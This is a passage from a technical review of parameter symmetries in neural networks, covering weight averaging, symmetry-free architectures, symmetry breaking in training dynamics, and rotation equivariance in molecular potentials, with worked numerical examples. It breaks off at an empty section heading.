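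We can see how this is possible by giving the small networks four hidden neurons, two of them idle. Let A have incoming weights (1, −1, 0, 0) and B have (0, 0, −1, 1), with outgoing weights equal to the incoming ones in both. Their average has weights of ½ and −½ throughout and computes 0.5x. The two networks use different neurons, so they don't interfere with each other in the average, but the output is half as large as it should be. If the layer had 1,000 neurons and each network used two chosen at random, the chance of no overlap would be 99.6%.

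Real networks can have a similar property, even though they don't leave most neurons idle. Ito and colleagues found that each layer's weights respond mainly to a few patterns in the layer below, and that when the networks are wide, A's weights respond only weakly to the patterns that B's neurons produce. When they weakened weight decay, the weights responded to more patterns, and the averaged networks stopped working.

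In a network with L layers, this kind of averaging divides the mean output by 2^(L−1). Shrinking the scores doesn't change which label scores highest, but it makes the network less confident and so raises the loss. The team therefore multiplied the scores by a constant, fitted on 20% of the test data, and measured the loss on the rest. Without that correction, a barrier in the loss remained.

Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, reorder neurons to make two networks interfere as little as possible, whereas reordering was originally used to make the networks as alike as possible. They then add the weights instead of averaging them, which avoids the shrinking. In the four-neuron example, the combined network computes 2x, the sum of the two outputs. The method works on narrower networks than plain averaging needs. It can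 also combine a network trained on handwritten digits with one trained on pictures of clothing. Weight matching struggles in this case, presumably because the two networks have few matching neurons.

### Building networks without the symmetry

Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, removed the symmetry in two ways. In their fixed-weight networks, some of each neuron's incoming weights are set at random and never trained. The positions of these fixed weights differ between neurons, so the trainable weights of two neurons are no longer interchangeable.

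Their altered-activation networks keep all the weights trainable but replace the usual activation function with one called FiGLU:

σ(z) = sigmoid(Fz) ⊙ z.

Here z is the list of summed inputs to a layer's neurons, F is a fixed random matrix, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Each neuron's summed input is thus multiplied by a gate that depends on the whole layer, in a different way for each neuron.

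Lim and colleagues proved that the fixed-weight design has no permutation symmetry if the constants are all zero, which amounts to cutting the connections. The proof starts from the input, whose order is fixed. Each neuron in the first layer has a different set of connections to the input, so swapping any two would change the wiring. The same argument applies to each later layer in turn. The proof doesn't cover nonzero constants, although the team used large ones in its experiments because they worked much better. The team also didn't prove that the design removes rescaling symmetry, and in a plain ReLU network with zero constants that symmetry survives, because multiplying zero by anything leaves it zero.

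The altered activation has stronger guarantees. With probability 1 over the choice of F, FiGLU has neither the permutation symmetry nor the scaling symmetry of ordinary activations. The team also proved that a two-layer network with square, invertible weight matrices has no parameter symmetries if its activation commutes with no linear transformation. The team did not show that FiGLU fully meets the condition on the activation.

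To measure the effect on averaging, the team trained at least five pairs of networks of each kind. Both networks in a pair had the same constants in the same positions. The table gives the barrier in test loss at the midpoint between the two networks. "Aligned" means reordered by one of the *Git Re-Basin* methods.

| Network and data | Standard | Standard, aligned | Altered activation | Fixed weights |
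|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, MNIST | 0.188 | −0.006 | 0.117 | −0.012 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.287 | 2.041 | 2.521 | 0.934 |
| ResNet at 8 times the width, CIFAR-10 | 2.640 | 0.509 | 1.492 | 0.031 |
| Graph network, citations between papers | 1.475 | 0.269 | 0.901 | 0.095 |

Fixed weights gave the lowest barrier in every row, without any reordering. (A negative barrier means the midpoint did better than the average of the two networks.) At ordinary width, the ResNet result varied a lot between pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.72. The altered activation helped everywhere, but less than alignment did.

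Lim and colleagues also measured the loss along the straight line from a network's starting weights to its trained weights. If the loss were a simple bowl, it would fall all the way along this line. The loss fell all the way for 26.3% of 300 standard ResNets, 87.3% of those with the altered activation (excluding 24 whose training failed), and all 300 of those with fixed weights.

Another experiment concerned Bayesian training, which often fits a bell-shaped distribution of plausible weights, as the Laplace approximation does. Such a distribution has only one peak, but a network with permutation symmetry has an equally good peak for every order of its neurons. For networks A and B above, the midpoint between the peaks is the useless all-zero network. The team expected networks without the symmetry to be easier to fit.

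Fixing weights mostly brought modest gains. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-20 with batch normalization improved from 56.8% to 58.4% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 did equally well with and without fixed weights. The exception was a plain network with 16 layers, which reached 13.5% on CIFAR-10, barely above chance, while the fixed-weight version reached 55.2%. The symmetry can't be the whole reason for that failure, because a standard network with eight layers has the same kind of symmetry and reached 56.4%.

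### What the intervention isolates

The altered activation has a weaker effect than the other design, although it has better proofs. If permutation symmetry were the only obstacle to averaging, both designs should have worked about equally well. Lim and colleagues suspect that the altered activation breaks the symmetry only at the level of neurons and not in the larger space of weights.

A simpler possibility is that the asymmetry was too small. FiGLU provably lacks the symmetry however small the entries of F are. In the graph network, they were so small that, for summed inputs of about 1, all the gates would start within about 0.01 of one half. The neurons would then be almost interchangeable, even though no exact symmetry remained. With entries this small, FiGLU is also nearly linear at the start of training, unlike the activation it replaced, so even its partial success may have another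 cause.

The fixed-weight design changes several things besides the symmetry. In the MNIST network, the constants were typically about 1 and the trained weights about 0.03. The ResNet had about 16% fewer trainable weights than its standard counterpart. In a separate collection of small ResNets, the fixed-weight networks reached 64.0% accuracy on new images and the standard ones 73.8%. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that the large constants could affect training in ways unrelated to symmetry.

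Some of the team's own results suggest that fixing weights does more than remove permutation symmetry. A network's starting and trained weights come from the same run, so their neurons are already in the same order, and mismatched neurons can't explain why the line between them behaves better with fixed weights. The team also trained predictors to estimate a network's accuracy from its weights. One kind of predictor ignores the order of the neurons by design, so removing permutation symmetry can't explain why its score (R², where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.855 for standard networks to 0.936 for fixed-weight ones.

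The most informative control removes the symmetry without adding large constants. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, did this by setting the constants to zero, the case Lim's theorem covers. The barrier stayed high, and reordering the trained networks lowered it about as much as it does for standard networks, even though these networks no longer had the symmetry. With large constants, plain networks averaged well without reordering, and ResNets did so to some degree.

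The barrier can remain even without the symmetry. Suppose the network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, with neuron 1 connected only to x₁ and neuron 2 only to x₂. Swapping the neurons' weights now generally changes the function. But suppose also that x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, as neighboring pixels nearly are in many images. One training run can then use neuron 1 for relu(x) and neuron 2 for relu(−x), while another does the reverse. Both networks are correct on all the data, but averaging their weights gives a network that outputs zero. Averaging fails for the same reason as before, because the neurons are still interchangeable on the data.

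Bürgin and colleagues therefore measure how much larger the trainable weights must be if two neurons trade roles. Suppose we add a constant σ to the incoming weight of neuron 1 and −σ to that of neuron 2. To reach incoming weights of 1 and −1, the trainable parts must be 1 − σ and −(1 − σ). To reach −1 and 1, they must be −(1 + σ) and 1 + σ. The total squared size of the trainable parts is 8σ larger in the second arrangement. With σ = 0 the two totals are equal, and with σ = 1 they are 0 and 8. Weight decay favors small weights, so the larger σ is, the more reliably different runs will settle on the same arrangement.

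In a large layer, the accuracy lost by averaging also depends on the data. If the inputs vary in only a few independent directions, many neurons have constants with nearly the same effect, and swapping the roles of these neurons makes little difference. Bürgin and colleagues derived a lower bound on the smallest difference between any two neurons. The bound is proportional to σ·√k·m^(−2/k) for m neurons and k directions. For 64 neurons and σ = 1, this expression is about 0.02 when k = 2, 1.0 when k = 8 and 4.4 when k = 32. When the team trained such networks on artificial data, averaging reduced accuracy by 46.4, 15.7 and 6.1 percentage points respectively, although the architecture lacked permutation symmetry in all three cases.

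The same reasoning probably explains why Lim and colleagues failed to distinguish neurons by fixing their biases. Each neuron has only one bias, so a layer's biases all lie on a single line, and many end up close together. The barriers for ResNet-20 ranged from 3.76 to 10.6, all higher than the standard network's 3.287.

Zero constants can also work if the data are suitable. Bürgin's team built a dataset from two independent numbers and copied each to between one and ten input positions. When each number appeared only once, a neuron cut off from it had no other input carrying it, and the networks averaged well. When each number appeared ten times, the barrier returned.

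Making neurons distinguishable can limit what a network learns and slow its training. If we fix the incoming weights of the two-neuron network at 1 and −1, every successful run must find the outgoing weights 1 and −1, so averaging always works. But the network can no longer learn what its hidden neurons respond to. Bürgin and colleagues proved that when the constants dominate, a two-layer ReLU network stays close to one with random, untrained hidden neurons, and there are functions it can't approximate well. Lim and colleagues found that standard ResNets took 11 passes through the data to reach 70% training accuracy, while the most strongly altered ones took up to 72.

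These results support a modified form of the original explanation. Averaging fails when different training runs give the same neuron different roles and the networks are too narrow to keep those roles from interfering. Exact permutation symmetry, together with random starting weights and a training rule that treats neurons alike, guarantees that nothing favors one assignment over another. But approximate interchangeability on the data has nearly the same effect, so in French and Saatsi's terms the outcome depends more on it than on the exact symmetry.

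Further controls could test this account. One would keep the large constants but restore some of the symmetry, by giving neurons in pairs the same incoming and outgoing constants in matching positions. Swapping the two neurons in a pair would then once again leave the network's function unchanged. If the barrier rose, it would be hard to attribute the rise to anything but the restored symmetry. If it stayed low, the large constants would be lowering it in some other way, perhaps by keeping all the trained networks close to one function. Matching the networks for accuracy and number of trainable weights would remove two more differences. Correcting the scale of the outputs, as Ito and colleagues did, would show how much of each barrier is only lost confidence.

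Another control would give the two networks different constants, for example by fixing A's incoming weights at (1, −1) and B's at (−1, 1). Neither network has a swap symmetry, yet after training they average to zero, just as the original pair did. One could object that these are two architectures instead of one, but if large networks behaved the same way, it would show that removing the symmetry isn't enough to make averaging work, and that it works in Lim's networks because both members of a pair have the same labels on their neurons.

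## Symmetry breaking as a general account of learning

Some researchers think parameter symmetries could explain most of what happens in deep learning. Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025) make the boldest version of this claim in *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*. They hypothesize that breaking and restoring these symmetries mainly determines how learning proceeds over time, how complex the learned function is, and which representations form. A representation is the pattern of activity that an input produces in a hidden layer.

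A network breaks a symmetry when its weights move from a setting that the symmetry leaves unchanged to one that the symmetry changes. It restores the symmetry when the weights move the other way. Part of this account has a short proof, but the evidence for the rest varies considerably in strength.

### Why identical neurons stay identical

Swapping two neurons leaves the list of weights unchanged only if the two neurons have identical weights. Ziyin and colleagues call such a setting a symmetric state. Other parameter symmetries have their own symmetric states. For example, flipping the signs of a tanh neuron's weights leaves the list unchanged only if those weights are all zero. The scale symmetry of a normalization layer has no usable symmetric state, because the weights would have to be zero and the layer would then divide by zero.

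Gradient descent can't separate two identical neurons. Let A and B be their lists of weights, and write the loss as ℓ(A, B).

1. Permutation symmetry means that ℓ(A, B) = ℓ(B, A) for every A and B.
2. If A = B, raising one of A's weights slightly therefore changes the loss by exactly as much as raising the matching weight of B.
3. The two neurons then have the same gradient, so they take the same step and are still identical afterward.

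Suppose both neurons have incoming weights 1 and 2 and outgoing weight 1. For the input (1, 2), each contributes 5 and the output is 10. If the target is 18 and the loss is half the squared error, one step with a learning rate of 0.001 gives both neurons incoming weights of 1.008 and 2.016 and an outgoing weight of 1.04.

The pair behaves like a single neuron with twice the outgoing weight, so its six weights do the work of three. This limits what the network can learn. The function f(x) = x, for instance, takes two different ReLU neurons, as in the averaging example. In general, a network in a symmetric state trains exactly like a smaller one, with one parameter for each independent direction in which the weights can move without leaving the symmetric state. (The main text of Ziyin and colleagues' paper mistakenly subtracts this number from the total. The appendix has the right count.)

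Two identical neurons stay identical even when training uses random batches, because both are updated on the same batch. Yang, Poggio and colleagues (2025) prove in *Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning* that this holds for any training rule that treats neurons alike. This includes Adam, provided its running averages for the two neurons also match.

A partial converse also holds. *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Zhao, Luo and Zhang, 2025) studies regions of weight space that gradient flow can never leave, whatever the data and the loss. It proves that in two-layer networks with a generic smooth activation function, all such regions come from symmetries. Symmetry therefore accounts for every limit that the architecture of these networks imposes on training by itself, but the path within those limits also depends on the data,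 the loss and the starting weights.

### Plateaus and sudden drops

Random starting weights almost never put a network exactly in a symmetric state, but small starting weights put it close to one. In the two-weight network f(x) = w₁w₂x, flipping the signs of both weights doesn't change the function, and the symmetric state is (0, 0). With the same training example as before, the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 4)². The gradient at (0, 0) is zero, but the point is a saddle, so the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.

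If both weights start at 0.001, the loss starts at 8. Under gradient flow, it is still 7.4 at time 1.5 but drops to 0.01 by time 2.3. The weights grow exponentially throughout the plateau, but at first they are too small to affect the output much.

Ziyin and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in a five-layer tanh network with 64 neurons per layer. They started its weights near zero and trained it for 50,000 steps, without weight decay, to imitate another network of the same design. They ordered the first layer's neurons by the size of their weights and tracked the distance between neighbors. The loss fell rapidly at about the times when these distances crossed a threshold. Networks with quadratic and sine activations gave similar results.

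This coincidence is weak evidence that breaking the symmetry causes the drops. Neurons whose weights are all near zero are also near one another, and the weights have to grow before the network can produce much output. Unless every neuron's weights grow in the same way, the neurons will separate as the network learns, whatever causes the learning. A better test would remove the network's symmetries and start it from weights that are just as small. Lim and colleagues' experiments don't settle this, because the large fixed weights they used changed other things besides the symmetry.

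Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, independently developed a broader theory of these jumps. On each plateau, the network acts like a narrower one, and each drop increases the number of neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads that it effectively uses. Identical neurons are one way this can happen, but there are others. For example, if all of one ReLU neuron's weights are twice another's, they stay that way under gradient flow, and one neuron could replace the pair.

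No reordering or rescaling leaves such a proportional pair unchanged, so it isn't a symmetric state under either symmetry. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that training visits saddles involving neurons that are zero, proportional or otherwise linearly dependent, rather than exact duplicates. In linear networks the two theories largely agree, because the symmetry that mixes hidden neurons has symmetric states of this kind. In ReLU networks, Zhang and colleagues' theory covers plateaus that permutation symmetry does not.

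Their theory also shows how much depends on the data. Suppose a linear network has to learn two independent patterns, with strengths 2 and 1, from starting weights of about 0.001. At first, the weights for the two patterns grow like e^(2t) and e^t. When the first set reaches 1, the second has reached only 0.03, so the loss falls in two stages with a plateau between them. If both patterns have strength 2, the network has the same symmetries as before, but both sets of weights grow together and the loss falls only once.

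In networks with quadratic activations, the stages instead come from differences between the neurons' starting weights. Large starting weights can remove the plateaus. By French and Saatsi's standard, the architecture explains why there are saddles near which training slows, but the number and length of the plateaus depend on the data and the starting weights.

Deep ReLU networks also start out simple when their weights are small. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) studies the best direction for leaving the saddle at zero. In this direction, the strongest pattern in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as strong as any other, so it is at least twice as strong by layer 16.

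### How weight decay can merge neurons

Weight decay pushes training back toward symmetric states. Suppose two neurons have the same incoming weights but outgoing weights of 3 and 1. Changing both outgoing weights to 2 doesn't change the function, but it lowers the sum of their squares from 10 to 8. In general, giving both neurons the average of their weight vectors lowers the sum of squares by half the squared distance between the original vectors.

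If the neurons' incoming weights differ too, averaging them usually changes the function and may raise the loss. But swapping the neurons leaves the loss unchanged, so a difference of d between them must give the same loss as a difference of −d. For small differences, any increase in loss from merging is therefore proportional to d², as is the reduction in the weight decay penalty. Weight decay favors merging if it is strong enough for that reduction to exceed the increase in loss. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (2023) uses this kind of argument to show that permutation symmetry, together with weight decay, tends to turn neurons into copies of each other.

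Ziyin and colleagues conjecture that this limits how many different neurons a trained layer can contain, however wide it is. They prove a special case. If γ·|θ|² is the weight-decay term and the loss has a curvature of at most K₀/m^α when there are m distinct neurons, then at the best solution

m ≤ (2K₀/γ)^(1/α).

For example, with K₀ = 1, α = 1 and γ = 0.01, the layer has at most 200 distinct neurons. This limit would help explain why very wide networks don't simply memorize their training data.

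The result relies on the curvature falling as the number of neurons rises. That is plausible if the network averages its neurons' contributions, but not if it adds them up. The theorem also covers a stricter smoothness condition, with an exponent q greater than 1, but only a constant loss can satisfy it, so this part has no practical use.

Ziyin and colleagues trained networks of different widths to copy a list of 300 random numbers. With weight decay or random batches, the rank of the learned weights (the number of independent directions they use) stopped growing as the networks got wider. This is less surprising given that the first layer has only 300 inputs, so its rank can't exceed 300 at any width.

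A second set of experiments varied the task. Networks trained with weight decay ended up with more nearly identical neurons when the labels were noisier, the inputs were weaker, or the network they were imitating had fewer neurons. A small transformer showed the same trends. These results fit the idea that the data and weight decay compete to determine how many neurons stay different. But the experiments varied the data and not the symmetry, so they don't show that a network without the symmetry would have learned a more complex function.

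### Neural collapse with and without the symmetries

The most direct test is to remove the symmetries and see whether the representation changes. In 2020, Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described neural collapse, in which the last hidden layer's responses to different images of the same class become almost identical late in the training of an image classifier. All pictures of dogs, for example, produce nearly the same pattern of activity.

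Ziyin and colleagues trained two ResNet18 image networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data. One was standard, and the other used the method of *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization* (2024), which adds fixed randomness to the model so that weight decay no longer favors symmetric states. They compared the networks' responses to 100 images, ten from each class. Images of the same class produced very similar responses in the standard network, but noticeably varied responses in the altered one. They conclude that neural collapse requires permutation symmetry.

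That conclusion is too strong for this experiment. According to the paper's appendix, both networks' responses still lay mostly along a few directions, and the altered network only had smaller gaps between the strong and weak directions. The difference became much clearer when the team made weight decay ten times as strong. At the ordinary setting, removing the symmetries seems to have weakened the collapse without eliminating it.

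The method also removes the symmetries and alters the effect of weight decay at the same time. Weight decay might promote neural collapse in some way that doesn't involve symmetry. To check this, researchers could keep the neurons interchangeable but have weight decay pull every weight in a layer toward the same nonzero number. If the collapse survived, that would strengthen the case for symmetry, but if it weakened as much as before, the change in weight decay could be responsible.

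Ziyin and colleagues accept that neural collapse may have other causes. They argue that an engineer who wants it needs to know only one way to produce it. This is reasonable engineering advice, but they give up the claim that symmetry is necessary.

### When different networks form the same representation

Ziyin and colleagues think symmetry is a central reason why separately trained networks often develop similar representations. Their main evidence is a surprising theorem about deep linear networks.

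A linear network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs can compute the same function, (2x₁, x₂), with different weights. One version passes both inputs to the hidden layer unchanged and then doubles the first. Another multiplies the inputs by 10 and 0.1 to produce the hidden responses, then multiplies those by 0.2 and 10. The inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) produce perpendicular hidden responses in the first version (cosine 0) and almost parallel ones in the second (cosine 0.9998).

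So the symmetry allows networks that compute the same function to have very different representations. The theorem shows that the noise from random batches can remove this freedom. The theorem applies to networks that fit the data as well as possible and have trained long enough for the noise to settle the weights in the directions where the loss is flat. Every hidden layer of one such network then matches every hidden layer of any other, apart from a rotation and an overall scale, even if the networks differ in depth and width and one network's inputs are first transformed by any invertible matrix. In the example, if the two inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the labels for both outputs are equally noisy, the cosine is 1/3 in every hidden layer.

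Ziyin and colleagues checked this by training two six-layer linear networks on differently transformed versions of the MNIST digits. The representations became almost perfectly aligned for every pair of layers, even though the networks were trained with Adam, which the theorem doesn't cover. The alignment also held in tanh networks.

The symmetry makes mismatched solutions possible, and the noise selects among them, so it is a mistake to attribute the alignment to "symmetry alone". If we replace the noise with very weak weight decay, the layers no longer match, although neither the symmetry nor the function has changed. In a network with two hidden layers that computes (2x₁, x₂), the smallest weights give a cosine of 0.23 in the first hidden layer and 0.43 in the second.

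In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for networks with one nonlinear hidden layer. They show that parameter symmetries can change a representation in three ways: scaling a neuron's activity, duplicating neurons, and adding neurons whose effects on the output cancel. To compare two representations, they measure how similar each network's responses are for every pair of inputs and correlate the two sets of similarities.

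If we widen a ReLU network with many inputs, we can usually bring this correlation with any chosen reference as close as we like to 1 or −1 without changing the function. With P test inputs, this takes at most P(P − 1)/2 − 1 neurons beyond the minimum the function needs, or 44 for ten images. Two networks can therefore compute the same function while their representations look opposite, and networks that compute different functions can have similar representations.

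These results concern what is possible, and training may reach only a small part of it. Theiss and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, only one set of similarities is possible for the solution with the smallest weights. This set is the same at every width, and each feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the function. Weight decay favors small weights, so here too regularization selects the solution. The results for linear and nonlinear networks both support the view that symmetry produces these effects only together with regularization or noise, which is the first alternative Ziyin and colleagues raise against their own hypothesis.

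### Whether something more general lies beneath

Ziyin and colleagues also suggest that symmetry may be a special case of something deeper, perhaps topology, the study of properties that survive stretching and bending. Three of the four researchers later worked on this idea with Yang. Yang and colleagues' theory treats a layer's neurons as points in space that move with each training step. If η is the learning rate and K is the largest curvature, one step multiplies the distance between two neurons by a factor between 1 − ηK and 1 + ηK. For example, if η = 0.01 and K = 20, the distance changes by at most 20%.

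As long as η is less than 1/K, two different neurons can therefore approach each other but never merge completely, so training never fully restores a broken permutation symmetry in a finite number of steps. Larger learning rates allow neurons to merge. The team tested this by training a network on MNIST, with its neurons initially spread over a sphere. Small learning rates preserved the hollow shape while the network learned, but large ones could destroy it.

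The theory applies to many architectures and optimizers, but it still depends on symmetry. Its proof assumes that the training rule treats all neurons alike, which for gradient descent follows from permutation symmetry. Zhang and colleagues' effective width is a better candidate for a more general account, since it covers proportional neurons as well as identical ones.

### The comparison with a magnet

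Above about 770 °C, the magnetic moments of the atoms in a piece of iron point in all directions and cancel out. As the iron cools below that temperature, neighboring moments line up, although the laws of physics favor no direction over any other. The laws keep their symmetry, but the state of the iron loses it. In the 1930s Lev Landau described such changes with a simple formula. For a magnet that can point only up or down, with magnetization m, the free energy (the quantity that the magnet minimizes at a given temperature) is roughly

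F = a(T − T_c)·m² + b·m⁴,

where T_c is the critical temperature and a and b are positive. Above T_c the minimum is at m = 0. Below it there are two minima, at equal distances on either side of zero.

The two-weight network has a loss of exactly this form. Let both weights equal w, let the target be a positive number y, and add weight decay of strength λ. The loss is then

L = ½y² + (λ − y)·w² + ½w⁴.

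Weight decay λ takes the place of temperature, and the target y takes the place of the critical temperature. If λ is greater than y, the best weights are zero and the network learns nothing. If λ is less than y, the best weights are w = ±√(y − λ). Magnetization in Landau's theory has the same square-root form, so to this extent the comparison is mathematical. With a target of 4, for example, weight decay of 5 gives w = 0 and weight decay of 3 gives w = ±1.

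The analogy between a magnet and a neural network is looser when applied to learning over time. A magnet's transition happens as the temperature changes, whereas a network's loss drops suddenly while all the training settings stay fixed. A closer match is a magnet that is cooled very quickly and then leaves its unstable, unmagnetized state.

A real magnet's transition is also a collective effect, sharp only because an enormous number of atoms influence one another. The two-weight network, by contrast, has a sharp transition with only two weights and no fluctuations. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, conclude that for large networks, both the existence of a sharp transition and the quantity that would mark it depend on the model. Physicists can sometimes work out the answer for a given model. *Saddle Hierarchy in Dense Associative Memory*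 (2025) analyzes one in which permutation symmetry does break spontaneously, and helps explain why it breaks fairly quickly when there are many training examples.

Huang and Deng also warn that neurons can take on specialized roles without removing the network's exact permutation symmetry. This doesn't undermine the comparison, because the laws governing a magnet also stay symmetric when it magnetizes. A better objection is that ordinary networks start with random weights, so training enlarges small differences that already exist between neurons instead of starting from an exactly symmetric state.

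Training noise also works differently from heat. Heating a magnet restores its symmetry because disordered arrangements far outnumber ordered ones. Noisy training can favor symmetric states too, but Ziyin and colleagues suggest that this is because the noise is weaker there. In the two-weight network with randomly varying targets, for instance, the gradient noise disappears at (0, 0). They acknowledge that nobody has yet turned this intuition into a full theory.

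They also compare the parameters a network gains by breaking a symmetry to Goldstone modes, slow, low-energy waves that appear when a physical system breaks a symmetry. But Goldstone modes arise only from continuous symmetries, such as rotation, and swapping two neurons is a discrete symmetry.

Two networks that have broken permutation symmetry in different ways can give the same output for every input, unlike magnets pointing north and south, which a compass can tell apart. The difference between the networks may show up only when somebody averages their weights.

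## Rotation symmetry built into networks for molecules

Designers deliberately build rotation symmetry into networks for chemistry to match a symmetry that molecules already have, whereas permutation symmetry is a by-product of how engineers build networks.

These networks are interatomic potentials. They take the kinds and positions of a set of atoms and predict the energy of the set and the force on each atom, which lets chemists simulate how the atoms move. Quantum-mechanical calculations give the same quantities accurately but slowly, so researchers train networks on the results of those calculations.

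### Energies that stay the same and forces that turn

The energy of an isolated molecule depends on the relative positions of its atoms. Rotating the whole molecule does not change the distances or angles between them, so the energy stays the same. This is a fact about the world that could fail, for instance if an electric field made the energy depend on the molecule's orientation. The force on an atom points in the direction in which the energy falls fastest, so it rotates with the molecule.

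Suppose atom A is at (0, 0), atom B is at (3, 4), and the energy is ½(d − 4)², where d is the distance between them. Here d = 5, so the energy is 0.5, and the force on B is (−0.6, −0.8), which points toward A. A quarter turn moves B to (−4, 3). The distance and energy stay the same, but the force becomes (0.8, −0.6), which is the old force rotated by the same quarter turn.

A network that receives only distances gets both properties right for every setting of its weights. *MatRIS* (2026) notes that bond angles can serve as inputs in the same way. The network predicts the energy, and the slope of the energy gives the forces. Alternatively, a network can predict forces directly by multiplying the arrow from A to B by a number that depends only on distances. In the example that number is −0.2, since −0.2 × (3, 4) = (−0.6, −0.8). More complex equivariant networks pass arrows and finer directional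 patterns from layer to layer, and combine them only in ways that make the results turn with the molecule.

An unconstrained network takes coordinates as input and has to learn the symmetry. Suppose it has fitted the energy at (3, 4), which is 0.5, with the formula 0.1x + 0.05y. Rotating that position by 90° to (−4, 3) should leave the energy unchanged, but the formula gives −0.25. The usual remedy is data augmentation, here training on randomly rotated copies of each example.

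The wrong formula would also spoil a simulation. It implies a force on B of (−0.1, −0.05) and an opposite force on A. The turning effect, x·F_y − y·F_x, is 3 × (−0.05) − 4 × (−0.1) = 0.25, so two isolated atoms at rest would start to spin around each other. The correct force has zero turning effect. Noether's theorem applies here to the network's predicted energy. If rotation leaves that energy unchanged, the simulated molecule conserves angular momentum.

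### How much data the symmetry saves

In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecules, showing each molecule once. When data are the limiting factor, the error falls in proportion to D^(−β), where D is the amount of data. A larger β means extra data help more.

| Network | How it treats rotation | β | Ten times the data divides the error by | Ten times the computing divides the error by |
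|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message-passing network | Unconstrained | 0.31 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| EGNN | Carries arrows | 0.39 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| GemNet-OC | Uses distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.50 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| eSEN | Carries finer directional patterns | 0.75 | 5.6 | 2.5 |

According to the fitted curves, the unconstrained network's loss is about 2.4 times eSEN's after 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations and 4.4 times after 10¹⁷. The ranking also held when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh compared the networks by hours of training instead of operations, which matters because equivariant networks often use graphics processors less efficiently.

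Symmetry alone can't explain the whole table. The last three networks all respect rotation, yet β nearly doubles from EGNN to eSEN. The step from the unconstrained network to EGNN is the smallest of the three. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also point out that rotation accounts for only three of the roughly 3n numbers that describe n atoms, which makes such a large change in the exponent hard to explain. How richly a network represents directions seems to matter at least as much as whether it is exactly symmetric.

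Augmenting the data with random rotations did not close the gap. When trained on 1% of the data, repeated 100 times, the unconstrained network overfitted without the rotations. With them, it improved at its usual rate, but eSEN's lead kept growing. Adding a penalty for asymmetry, computed on five rotated copies of each molecule, made training take about six times as much compute and did not change how much the network gained from extra compute.

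### Why the scaling studies disagree

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, compared a standard transformer with an equivariant transformer of similar design at predicting the motion of solid objects that fall and collide. With budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations, the equivariant network's loss was about half the other's. The fitted curves put the ratio of the standard network's loss to the equivariant network's at about 2.3 for the smallest budget and 1.8 for the largest, but the difference in slope is within the margin of error, so the advantage did not clearly grow or shrink.

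In that study, Brehmer and colleagues found that augmentation did close the gap in data efficiency. At a fixed budget of 10¹⁸ operations, the equivariant network did much better on small datasets unless they trained the standard transformer on randomly transformed copies of the examples over thousands of passes through the data. When every example was new, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant network stayed ahead. However, they compared calculated operation counts, and two models with the same count could differ in training time by as much as a factor of ten.

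A third study seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs*, Qu, Wood and colleagues (2026) built AllScAIP, a transformer that has to learn rotation symmetry from data, and tested whether it benefits from extra inputs describing angles and distances. With 85 million weights and 4 million training examples, leaving these inputs out raised the force error by 10% and the energy error by 8%. With 102 million examples, leaving them out raised the force error by only 3% and lowered the energy error by 4%. The model also ran 3.6 times as fast without them. A smaller model, with 35 million weights, still needed the inputs even on the larger dataset.

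This result doesn't contradict the table, because neither version of AllScAIP was exactly symmetric; Qu and colleagues removed geometric information, not equivariance. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used a plain message-passing network as their unconstrained model because ordinary transformers trained unstably in their experiments, and they limited every model to what fits on one graphics processor. A better unconstrained design might have narrowed the gap they found. The three studies support the modest conclusion that built-in symmetry helps at compute budgets up to about 10¹⁹ operations, by an amount that depends on the task and the network it is compared with. Creed, Rein and colleagues (2026), in *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models*, still list the choice between better models and more data among the field's open questions.

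Even Qu's team built some structure into AllScAIP rather than leaving everything to be learned. The model is symmetric under shifts and under reordering of atoms, and it can compute forces as the slope of an energy. Symmetry under reordering is uncontroversial because a transformer has it without any added machinery, as long as the engineer doesn't encode the order of the inputs.

### AlphaFold changes course

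The best-known move away from built-in rotation symmetry came from protein science. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 (2021) predicted the shapes of proteins with an equivariant structure module, whose attention mechanism gave the same results however the whole protein was turned. AlphaFold 3 (2024) replaced that module with a diffusion model, which starts from randomly scattered atoms and removes the noise step by step. The diffusion model works on raw coordinates and learns from randomly rotated examples.

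According to *Zatom-1* (2026), the success of AlphaFold 3 shifted opinion among molecular modelers toward the view that equivariant networks are slower, harder to train and generally inferior. But AlphaFold 3 also changed how structures are generated and which molecules are covered, among other things, so its success shows that a network can do without equivariance, but not that equivariance did harm. In a more direct comparison described in *Zatom-1*, an equivariant counterpart of the paper's own transformer learned faster and reached higher validation scores on molecular tasks.

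### How symmetric unconstrained networks become

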